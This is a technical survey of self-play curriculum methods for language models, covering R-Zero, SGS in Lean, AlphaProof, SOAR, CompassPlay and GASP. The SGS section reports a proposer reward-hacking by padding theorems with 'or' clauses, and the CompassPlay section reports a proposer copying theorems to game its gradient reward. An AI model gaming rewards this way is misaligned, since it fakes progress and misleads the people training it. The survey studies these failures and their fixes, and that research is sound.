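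The reason is selection bias, which enters in two ways. First, the vote picks whichever answer did best in one small sample. Suppose the solver gives answers A and B 40% of the time each. In ten attempts, A might get five votes and B three. A becomes the answer key with an apparent agreement of 50%, but it will average 40% in fresh attempts. Yang and colleagues found that support for the chosen answer fell by 4.1 percentage points in R-Zero and 8.6 in Agent0. When they chose the answer independently of the sample, support changed by at most 0.2 points.

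The filter also adds a bias, because it judges each question from only ten attempts. If the solver gives the same answer to a question 80% of the time, the question is too easy for R-Zero's band, but it still has a 32% chance of passing. If a question like this passes and is tested again with ten new attempts, it has a 68% chance of falling outside the band. A proposer that writes many easy questions will therefore get a good number of them into the training set by luck.

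Some of the movement is noise. A question with a true agreement of exactly 50% lands outside the band 11% of the time, and a question that is really too easy may land inside it twice. The 42.0% therefore shows that a single set of ten answers is a poor guide to a question's difficulty, not that 42.0% of the questions have the wrong true difficulty.

Yang and colleagues ran a separate test on another system, Skill-SP, using tasks with verified answers to remove doubts about the answer key. After each of 96 training updates, they measured the probability that the model gave to correct answers on problems outside the training batch. This probability did not rise after 60 of the updates.

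They also prove that no rule based only on the solver's behaviour before an update can prevent this. Suppose the solver has identical solve rates in two situations, but the same update would improve it by Δ in the first and worsen it by Δ in the second. The rule receives the same information in both, so it must keep the update with the same probability k. Its expected loss is (1 − k)Δ in the first, from rejecting a good update, and kΔ in the second, from keeping a bad one. These sum to Δ, so at least one is Δ/2 or more. The proof shows only that such pairs can exist, while the Skill-SP test gives some idea of how often a well-chosen task fails to help.

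### Checking an update before keeping it

The proposed remedy, HeirCommit, tests the updated model instead of the task. It freezes the new model and compares it with the old one on 32 fresh questions, with four attempts each. The program keeps the new model if it scores higher and otherwise restores the old one. The questions have to be fresh because an update that won an earlier comparison may have won by luck.

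Yang and colleagues applied the check to 64 updates from each of three systems. Here a harmful update is one that made correct answers less likely on a separate set of problems:

| System | Harmful updates, out of 64 | Updates the check accepted | Harmful updates among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49 | 15 | 2 |
| Skill-SP | 37 | 25 | 4 |
| Agent0 | 30 | 33 | 5 |

The check also rejected some useful updates: two of R-Zero's 15, six of Skill-SP's 27 and six of Agent0's 34.

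A lower probability for correct answers does not always mean lower accuracy. In the same study, ten rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average from 25.8 to 28.8, even though most of the audited R-Zero updates counted as harmful. This average covers a harder set of benchmarks than Huang and colleagues used.

In Yang and colleagues' own training loop, the check's answer keys are also majority answers, limited to questions with at least 70% agreement. The check can miss a mistake that the old and new models share, and it provides little information about questions on which the solver's answers still disagree.

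The test is also noisy. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the lead a new model needs to keep the chance of accepting a useless or harmful update below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5% and 32 questions, the required lead is 43 percentage points, which no single round could plausibly deliver. Lowering the required lead to 5 points would take about 2,400 questions. In practice the researchers accepted any lead above zero, so the formula's guarantee does not apply.

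Their full system, EvoHeir, trains two candidate updates per round and reuses good solutions even from updates it rejects. After ten rounds it averaged 31.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.0 for Agent0 and 28.8 for R-Zero, over three runs each. Removing the final check lowered its average to 29.8, the largest drop from removing any one part. The researchers calculate that the full system uses about 24% more compute than a basic loop. When they cut its compute by a fifth and gave three simpler versions the same amount, it scored lowest of the four, because the checks left too little for training.

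## Self-Guided Self-Play: inventing theorems on the way to unsolved ones

R-Zero's answer keys got worse because only the model itself checked its answers. Formal mathematics removes that problem. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write theorems and proofs as code. A proof is usually a series of tactics, which are commands that each simplify what is left to prove. A small program called the kernel checks the result, and Lean rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A model can therefore practise on theorems that nobody has yet proved in Lean without being rewarded for wrong proofs.

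Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving, so choosing problems is as hard as before. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), a 2026 algorithm for solving as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, called targets. Each theorem the proposer writes is meant to help solve one of the targets.

### Why direct attempts run dry

The targets came from a large collection of school, competition and undergraduate problems that software had translated into Lean. The researchers removed theorems that existing provers found easy or whose negation a prover could prove. They then sampled 5,000 of the rest and dropped those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. Some false theorems probably remain, because automatic translation can lose a condition. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) examined 20 unproved theorems from a similar collection, LeanWorkbook, and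 found that 13 were unprovable. Even a perfect prover might therefore score well below 100% on such a set.

With plain reinforcement learning, the model attempts the targets directly and trains on whatever proofs turn out to be correct. This works until the easier targets are gone. At one point in Dong and Ma's experiments, their model made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unproved theorems, and 131 of them succeeded, about one in 19,000. The rest gave the model nothing to learn from. (This test used Isabelle, another proof checker.)

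Their self-play system, STP, fills the gap with theorems the model can sometimes prove. The proposer takes a theorem the solver has already proved and a lemma from its proof, and writes a variation. For example, it turned the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 into the harder claim that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The solver attempts each variation 32 times. The proposer trains on the variations the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, as long as the proof used the lemma. Further filters remove inelegant statements.

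At the same point in training, the solver proved at least 47% of the variations. In a separate experiment with Lean, STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct proofs. The 13.2% came from a different model, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of self-play. However, STP also did better than expert iteration when Dong and Ma gave both methods the same number of attempts per round.

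### One round of SGS

STP's proposer works outwards from solved theorems, and its reward does not depend on whether a variation helps with an unsolved one. In SGS, the proposer starts from the unsolved theorems instead. SGS also adds a third role, the Guide, which scores the quality of the proposer's theorems. All three roles begin as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to write Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

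1. For each unsolved target, the proposer writes one related theorem that should be simpler to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every practice theorem and every target, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward equal to a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's quality score.

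As in AZR, the difficulty score is 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if all eight attempts fail. SGS also sets it to 0 if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in that round. For the quality score, the Guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also sets a redundancy mark to 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and to 0 otherwise. The score is

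relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

unless the complexity is 3 or 4, in which case it is 0. The maximum is 8. Suppose the target is an unsolved inequality about the sides of a triangle. The table shows what four made-up practice theorems could earn, assuming that none is among the easiest 30%:

| Practice theorem | Proofs in eight attempts | Difficulty score | Quality score | Reward |
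|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same inequality, with the sides in order of length | 2 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| A short, unrelated fact about prime numbers | 1 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
| The inequality, joined by "or" to three unrelated claims | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| The target itself, with its variables renamed | 0 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

The unrelated fact still earns two-thirds as much as the useful special case, so the Guide protects better against clutter than against irrelevance. The relevance of the practice depends largely on the proposer's prompt, which contains the target and an instruction to propose a theorem that would help prove it.

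The proposer gets no reward for copying the target theorem, because the solver fails the copy just as it fails the original. Copying can be rewarded if the proposer starts from solved theorems, as in *CompassPlay* (2026), where a proposer with a gradient-based reward learned to copy the theorem in its prompt.

In SGS, the model writes its own practice problems, but it had outside help. The original model often failed to give its ratings in a usable format, so the researchers trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, a more general language model. They also wrote the Guide's scoring rules by hand. During a long trial run, they read the proposer's theorems and changed the instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The rules therefore reflect human knowledge of how this particular proposer goes wrong, and the experiments do not show whether a model could have worked them out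 for itself.

### Results on the targets

The researchers first tuned three forms of plain reinforcement learning and chose the best one as the baseline. They measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets solved at least once so far. To estimate where each run would level off, they fitted a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the number of attempts the model has generated, R₀ is the solve rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and B controls how quickly the curve approaches it. M is the number of attempts at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7% higher than for plain reinforcement learning. SGS also passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so its advantage doesn't depend on extrapolating its own curve.

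SGS solved about 130 of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved, or almost 10%. This comparison favours SGS, because the baseline stopped after 4 million generations while SGS continued to 8 million. At eight attempts per target per round, the baseline had tried each theorem about 1,200 times. SGS went through the targets more than 230 times, so it tried each one over 1,800 times.

The 1,346 theorems are also defined as the ones that a single baseline run failed to solve, and a second run of the same method would probably solve a few by luck. But SGS made steady progress on them from the beginning, so the extra generations can't explain all of its success.

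After 6.3 million generations, SGS had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model, which had four attempts at each. By then the smaller model had trained on these theorems and attempted each one well over a thousand times, so the comparison shows how much practice can improve a model's results on a fixed set, not which model is better at mathematics in general.

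SGS overtook STP on the 3,323 targets after about a million generations. The two systems differ in where the proposer starts, how they filter its theorems and how they train the solver, so we can't tell from this result alone which difference matters.

If the practice theorems act as stepping stones, the solver should start to prove them before it proves the target. The researchers looked for this in the last 300 targets that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to its first proof of a target, more of the practice theorems written for that target became suitable for training. This fits the stepping-stone explanation, but the same pattern would appear if the solver were improving at the whole topic for other reasons and proving the simpler theorems first.

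### Hard practice with no destination

To find out which parts of SGS matter, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. In one version, the proposer saw no target, only a fixed prompt to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics, and its reward was the difficulty score alone.

This proposer wrote many theorems that the solver found hard but not impossible, yet the solver proved no more of the targets than it did under plain reinforcement learning. The practice was well chosen by the usual measures and provided plenty of learning signal, but what the solver learned did not carry over to the targets.

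The prompt may have worsened the result, because it suggested areas as different as calculus and logic, while the targets are mostly competition-style problems. A proposer told to write competition problems might have done better, even without seeing any particular target. The experiment therefore shows that difficulty alone is not enough, but it doesn't show how specific the guidance has to be.

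### How the proposer hacks its reward

In another version, the proposer saw the targets, but its reward no longer included the Guide's score. This version solved substantially more targets than plain reinforcement learning, so most of SGS's advantage comes from writing practice problems for specific targets rather than from the Guide.

After about 4 million generations, however, the proposer began writing theorems with long conclusions made of many claims joined by "or". The share of its theorems with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as a target's. The solver also had more practice theorems it could train on, but the extra practice did not lead to more solved targets.

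This is an example of reward hacking, in which a learner collects a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. "Or" probably works so well because Lean accepts a proof of "A or B or C" if the solver proves any one of the three. Adding claims therefore makes the theorem more likely to be provable, but the solver still has to find the right claim. If only A is provable and the solver picks a claim at random, two-thirds of its attempts fail because it picked the wrong one. The theorem then has a low but non-zero solve rate, which gives it a high difficulty score, and the solver mostly gets practice in picking out the provable claim.

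The Guide stops this by giving overly complex conclusions a score of 0. With the Guide, the length of conclusions and the share containing "or" stayed close to those of the targets. No validity gate would stop the problem, since the theorems are well-formed and Lean verifies their proofs.

Other provers have had similar trouble. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that STP needed its filters because the proposer wrote artificially complicated theorems. In Minimo, a 2024 system that learned mathematics from axioms, the proposer's theorems became longer rather than deeper.

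Chen and Li offer a way to describe what goes wrong. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every possible version of the prover would have nearly the same success rate on both. In each round, the prover trains on some theorems, and the proposer moves at random from those theorems to linked ones. They prove that if every finite set of theorems has enough links leading out of it, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

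That number can grow without much progress, for instance if the prover masters ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of one the prover already knows. Two provers might each know six theorems, but if one prover's six are all close together, it will have fewer new theorems within reach. A proposer that keeps adding "or" clauses may increase the first count while barely changing the second.

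### How much the Guide adds

The evidence that the Guide keeps the theorems clean is much stronger than the evidence that it helps the solver reach more targets. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 theorems.

To see how stable such estimates are, the researchers refitted the curve for the main SGS run 100 times, each time using a random half of the data. The estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The Guide's gain is only slightly larger. When they instead left out the last 30% of the data, the estimated ceiling fell by 1.6%, as much as the Guide's gain.

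These checks measure how well a curve fits one run, but not how much a second run with the same settings would differ, which could matter more. Still, the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, not just in the extrapolation. The proposer without the Guide also degenerated only about halfway through, so the gap might widen in a longer run.

The researchers expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest targets, because which practice theorems are helpful changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour the kinds of theorem that were soon followed by a solved target. *CompassPlay* instead bases the proposer's reward on the solver's gradients. In single runs on the same targets, it solved 2,031, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty alone.

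### A solver with too little variety

The proposer also depends on the solver, and it runs out of feedback if the solver's attempts hardly differ.

Suppose there are 100 practice theorems and the solver's average solve rate is 40%. If it has a 40% chance on every attempt at every theorem, about 98 of the 100 will produce both successes and failures in eight attempts, and most can earn the proposer a reward. If it writes the same proof every time it attempts a given theorem, it will always prove 40 of the theorems and never prove the other 60, so every difficulty score will be 0 even though the average is still 40%.

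This happened when the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell rapidly, and the proposer stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without practice theorems. The Guide and the targets were still in place but couldn't make up for the missing reward.

SGS normally uses a simpler update that makes correct proofs more likely and skips any theorem the solver proves more than half the time. Skipping those theorems probably helps preserve variety, because the solver doesn't keep reinforcing proofs it already finds easily. Entropy still declined slowly when the researchers used this update without practice theorems, and it stayed stable only in the full system. They suggest that the solver and proposer support each other, because new practice theorems keep the solver's attempts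 varied, and varied attempts give the proposer informative rewards.

The result doesn't rule out methods like CISPO. The researchers expect that such methods could work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they tested neither.

### A proposer that never learns

The easiest way to prevent reward hacking is to leave the proposer untrained. In SGS, an untrained proposer did better than plain reinforcement learning but worse than a trained one, even when the trained one had no Guide and eventually filled its theorems with "or" clauses.

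The frozen proposer failed because it kept writing the same range of theorems while the solver improved, so fewer and fewer of them were hard enough to train on. When none are left, the solver can train only on the targets it has been failing to prove, and SGS becomes plain reinforcement learning.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, also uses a fixed problem generator, but on a much larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it prepares for a single hard theorem. Gemini, Google's general language model, writes simplifications, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogies for the target, guided by examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, for up to 15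 rounds. This yields hundreds of thousands of variants per target. Finally, a copy of the prover trains on the target and its variants together.

SGS writes at most one practice theorem per target in each round, or a few hundred over a whole run, so AlphaProof's supply should last far longer. AlphaProof also gets more out of each variant because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so disproving a false variant still provides training data. In SGS, a false theorem earns the proposer no reward and gives the solver no proof to train on. However, AlphaProof's method relies on a teacher, since a separate, more general model writes the practice problems for its 3-billion-parameter prover.

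Hubert and colleagues compared this training with simply letting the prover search for longer. They used 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, and 189 from the Putnam, an undergraduate one. Compute is in hours or days on one TPU, Google's AI chip:

| Method | Average compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
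| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved more problems than the longest search, but it used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. For search, each tenfold increase in compute added roughly 4 to 4.5 percentage points. From the 12-hour search to 500 days of training on variants, each tenfold increase added about 5 to 5.5. If search had kept improving at its earlier rate, it would have come fairly close to the result from training on variants. Search may well have slowed down instead, but the table doesn't include a search of equal length, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the variants.

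The scores were still rising between 50 and 500 days, so this fixed supply of variants had not run out as the frozen proposer's did. Hubert and colleagues did not test a generator that learns from the prover's results, so it is unclear whether one would have reached the same scores with less compute.

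## SOAR: rewarding practice problems for the progress they cause

AZR, R-Zero and SGS reward the proposer before it is clear whether its problems taught the solver anything. A more direct rule is to train a copy of the solver on the problems and reward the proposer for any improvement. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a system called SOAR and tests it on mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each.

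### Problems with no observed success

A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it. If its true solve rate is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts. In this study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, made fresh attempts at the hard problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It succeeded in 0.3% of the attempts and solved 7.5% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. In a shorter account of the work, Sundaram and colleagues explain that this is unsurprising because, if every solve rate is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 128 failures is 1/130, or about 0.8%.

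The model was therefore close to deadlock on these problems. Training on them directly, with 32 attempts per problem, raised the share solved at least once in 32 attempts from 7.5% to 9.6%, but longer training lowered it again. Training with 128 attempts per problem raised the share to 12.4%, though results varied widely between runs. *POPE* (2026) describes the same stall, in which the model keeps improving on easy problems but stops learning from hard ones, even with larger batches and longer runs.

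Easier problems can end the stall, but only if they are the right ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through star-shaped graphs, which have several branches leading out from a centre. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, four training algorithms never produced a success, although three of them were designed for rare rewards. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, a standard algorithm learned to solve the hard graphs too.

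Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could look up the answer without searching. All three kinds of easier graph gave the model successes to learn from, so their solve rates would not have shown which kind was useful.

In programming tasks, partial credit can also break the deadlock. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model first earned credit for the share of tests its program passed, and later had to pass them all. A wrong final answer in mathematics usually earns no partial credit, so SOAR relies on easier problems, which the model has to write itself.

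### Two nested loops

SOAR starts with two copies of the model, a proposer and a solver. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, in four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on the questions for ten updates.
3. Each copy makes one attempt at each of 64 hard problems, and the program compares its accuracy with that of the solver before training.
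4. The average gain of the four copies becomes the reward for every question in the set.
5. The program restores the original solver and updates the proposer.

The inner loop (steps 2 and 3) trains solvers, and the outer loop trains the proposer. In the proposer's update, each set's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If the four sets raise accuracy by 3, 1, 0 and 0 points, the first gets an advantage of 3 − ⅓, or about 2.67, and the second gets 1 − 1 = 0. The slope rule in Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning also rewards progress, but it measures progress on the task the learner has just practised, while SOAR measures it on other problems.

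The proposer never sees the hard problems. Its prompt suggests subject areas and a format, and it learns what kind of question helps only from the rewards. In early trials, the prompt also included example questions, and the proposer often copied them. The program checks only that it can read the answer to a question, not whether the answer is right or the question makes sense.

SOAR has a promotion rule so that the solver doesn't always return to its starting point and lose its progress. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, one of the copies trained on the best set becomes the new solver, and the program stores that set. Rewards then drop until the proposer finds questions that suit the improved solver. In one run, promotions came at about rounds 27 and 86.

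These gains are small. Three rounds involve 48 trained copies and 3,072 attempts at hard problems, so a gain of one point is about 31 extra correct answers. If no set changes the results, all four rewards are 0 and the proposer learns nothing, which recreates the deadlock in the proposer. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the reward as potentially sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. SOAR could start because its hard problems were nearly, but not completely, impossible for the model.

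SOAR also requires a lot of computation. Each round trains 16 copies of the solver, so a full run of 200 rounds trains 3,200. One run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs (the chips used to train such models), or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours.

### Gains on the hard problems

The researchers took hard problems from three collections and used half of each for training and half for testing. MATH supplied 719 hard problems out of 5,000, HARP 1,428 out of 4,768 and OlympiadBench 316 out of 674. They ran SOAR on MATH and HARP only. Afterwards they trained fresh solvers on the hard problems together with different kinds of practice. The table shows the share of test problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts:

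| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Plus questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Plus SOAR's stored questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6% (from MATH), 12.0% (from HARP) |
| Plus 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| Plus all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

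SOAR's questions roughly doubled the result of direct training on MATH and also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used to select them. But the solver's success rate on a single attempt stayed low, rising from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP. Ordinary human-written problems mostly worked as well or better, so SOAR is mainly useful where such problems aren't available.

The paper's first finding is that writing useful practice problems and solving hard ones are separate abilities. After training, the proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, even though its questions helped other copies of the model solve them. The original model could already write useful problems to some extent. Some solvers trained on an untrained proposer's questions did about as well as those trained on SOAR's, and SOAR mainly made good results more reliable. Sundaram's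 slides in *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* mention similar trends in 8-billion-parameter models but give no figures.

### Progress or difficulty as the reward

The second finding comes from a comparison with AZR's difficulty reward. The researchers changed only the proposer's reward and kept the rest of the procedure. They then measured the variety of the questions with the Vendi score and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge their quality:

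| Source of questions | Vendi score | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| Proposer rewarded for progress | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's stored questions | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

The difficulty reward rose smoothly during training while the questions became more alike. Training on this reward also gave less predictable results. One of the three proposers trained on it wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections, whereas solvers taught by different progress-trained proposers improved at about the same pace.

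Three proposers are too few to show how often the difficulty reward fails. Unlike R-Zero's, this version also had no penalty for repetition, and adding one might have kept the questions more varied. The progress reward kept them varied without a penalty, perhaps because practicing a narrow set of questions does little to improve performance on a varied set of hard problems.

### Do practice problems need correct answers?

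Only about a third of SOAR's stored questions had a correct answer, compared with more than half of the difficulty-trained proposer's, yet the solver learned more from SOAR's. One SOAR question asks for the value of x given f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), but doesn't say what f(x) equals. Its listed answer is 2. The paper's third finding is that a question's structure and clarity matter more than the correctness of its answer.

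The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because the two sets of questions also differ greatly in variety. A cleaner test would train two solvers on the same questions, one with the original answers and one with corrected answers.

Many wrong answers may also have little effect on the update, because a solver's 32 attempts all get similar marks if none of them matches the answer. Most of the improvement could then come from the questions with correct answers. A third of 128 questions is about 42, and on MATH, 128 ordinary problems worked as well as 6,750, so a few dozen good questions might help a lot. The same reasoning explains why the difficulty-trained proposer gave more correct answers, since its reward is 0 unless some of the solver's attempts match its answer.

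Wrong answers can still do harm. R-Zero, for example, chooses its answer keys by vote, which can reinforce a solver's mistakes. SOAR, by contrast, keeps a set of questions only after training on it has improved results on problems with known answers.

### CompassPlay: comparing gradients

*CompassPlay* uses gradients to estimate a problem's training value without training on it. A gradient shows how a model's loss, its error on some text, would respond to a small change in each weight. A training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. If two problems have gradients that point the same way, a step that reduces the loss on one should also reduce it on the other.

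Let g be the gradient on a correct solution to a proposed problem, and g_ref the average gradient on solutions to a set of reference problems. For a small step of size η, the loss on the reference problems falls by approximately

η (g · g_ref)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. This product also grows with the length of g, so a proposer could raise it by writing problems with large gradients. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths and rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

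reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Suppose a model has only two weights and g_ref is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product with g_ref of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A problem with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 but a cosine of 1, so its reward is higher. Only problems that the solver gets right in some but not all of eight attempts can receive this reward.

The main experiment put this reward into AZR. The practice tasks were still programs, but the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. Averaged over three runs each, CompassPlay scored 50.4% in mathematics and 58.4% in coding, compared with 47.7% and 56.9% for AZR's own reward. The mathematics gain is uncertain because CompassPlay's scores varied by nearly 3 points between runs. Computing gradients also takes time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours,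 CompassPlay was ahead by only 0.7 points in mathematics and 1.0 in coding.

The researchers also built their own version of SOAR. Its coding average fell from 46.6% to 42.2% over 109 GPU-hours, while a full CompassPlay run took 95. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because they ran it only once, for 20 rounds, and with five changes to the method. In the SOAR run described above, the first promotion came after round 20.

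In the Lean experiment, the proposer did see the reference, a theorem the solver had already proved. The gradient on that theorem's proof served as g_ref. The best match for a theorem's gradient is the theorem itself, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. In an earlier round, 77.5% were the original theorem with only the names changed.

Multiplying the reward by 1 − J fixed the copying. J is the number of distinct symbols and words the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. Near-copies fell below 0.5%, and the solver reached the same final result as with a difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward. Each version ran only once, so these comparisons are tentative. The evidence of copying is much clearer, and it fits SOAR's early trouble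 with example questions.

### GASP: an easier problem, then a harder one

GASP deliberately shows its proposer the hard problems. To find problems that ordinary training could not solve, Jana and colleagues started with 601 programming-contest problems and kept only those that a 7-billion-parameter model failed in all 100 attempts at every saved stage of three training runs. They then dropped any that an AZR-trained model or a model from one further training run could solve, which left 146.

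The proposer sees one of these targets and writes an easier variant. If the solver gets it right in 30% to 70% of ten attempts, the proposer writes a harder variant of the easier one, this time without seeing the target. The solver should get that right in 10% to 50% of attempts. The rewards within these ranges, for a solve rate p, are

easier variant: [4p(1 − p)]⁵
harder variant: 10p[(1 − p)/0.9]⁹

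Both peak at 1, the first when p is 50% and the second when p is 10%. A problem outside its range earns −0.5. GASP also rejects any proposal worded almost identically to an earlier one.

In one example, the target problem is to count the cells that someone in iron armour can reach on a grid with magnets, which stop anyone who steps next to them. The easier variant is to find the largest open area in a maze, and the harder one allows diagonal connections. Both give practice in searching a grid, but the harder variant leaves out the magnets' effect, the part that makes the target unusual. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that the proposer often borrows surface details or just adds constraints.

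Across three runs, GASP solved 11 different targets out of 146, with six, three and three in the individual runs. A target counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded at any stage of training, and many were solved at one stage and missed at the next. Some of these successes may be due to luck. A problem that a model solves once in 5,000 tries has about a 55% chance of going unsolved in the initial filter's 3,000 attempts, and the model could easily solve it in several thousand more. However, training directly on the 146 targets solved none.

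On newer contest problems, GASP solved 33.7% at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for AZR and 33.1% for training on the original human-written problems. GASP's score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test to pick the best stage of each run.

It is unclear whether the two-step sequence matters. Proposing only hard variants solved two targets, but proposing only medium ones solved 11, as many as the full method. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared linked chains of easy, medium and hard coding problems with unlinked problems of the same difficulty, and found that linking them brought only modest, inconsistent gains.

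### What each method has to be given

All three methods count as teacher-free, but they still depend on people for a destination:

| Method | What people supply | What the proposer sees | What marks the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Hard problems with final answers: 359 from MATH or 714 from HARP | Subject areas only | The proposer's own answers |
| CompassPlay, coding | 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions | Its own earlier tasks | Python |
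| CompassPlay, Lean | 3,323 theorem statements, without proofs | A theorem the solver has proved | Lean |
| GASP | 146 hard coding problems, with tests to identify them | A hard problem, then only its easier variant | Python |

SOAR's main results also mix two kinds of training, since the fresh solvers practised on both the given hard problems and the proposer's questions. The promoted solvers are a better test of self-chosen practice because they trained only on the proposer's questions. They still solved 18.1% of the test problems in MATH and 11.8% of those in HARP within 32 attempts, nearly as many as the fresh solvers.

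These requirements limit where each method can be used. SOAR needs the final answers to its targets because it cannot measure progress without them. The coding version of CompassPlay needs full solutions, but it gets a usable gradient even from a reference problem the solver always fails. GASP's rewards depend only on the practice problems, so its proposer could work from a problem that nobody has solved.

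## How large the next problem should be: PowerPlay, visual Sudoku and household instructions

A learner can attempt a hard problem whole or work up to it through smaller ones. Granularity is the size of the problems or steps it works on. Smaller steps are easier to learn, but there are more of them, and each takes time to set up and check.

### The cost of a step

Here is an invented example. A task requires 20 choices between two options, and all 20 must be right. The learner guesses k choices at a time and moves on once a whole block is right, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. Each stage also has a fixed cost equal to 100 attempts, for preparing the stage and checking that earlier ones still work. The total is

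(20/k)(2ᵏ + 100)

| Choices per stage, k | Stages | Cost per stage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 102 | 2,040 |
| 2 | 10 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 4 | 132 | 528 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,124 | 2,248 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,676 | 1,048,676 |

Learning five choices at a time takes the least total effort. Learning them one at a time takes about four times as much, and attempting the whole task at once takes nearly 2,000 times as much. The best block size depends on the fixed overhead. With no overhead, learning one choice at a time takes 40 attempts, and no larger block does better. With an overhead of 1,000, blocks of ten take slightly less effort than blocks of five.

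The formula measures how much effort learning takes, not how well the learner would do on a different task. The learner ends up knowing the same 20 choices whatever the block size. The formula also assumes that the learner never makes a mistake on a block it has finished, which is unrealistic for long chains of skills.

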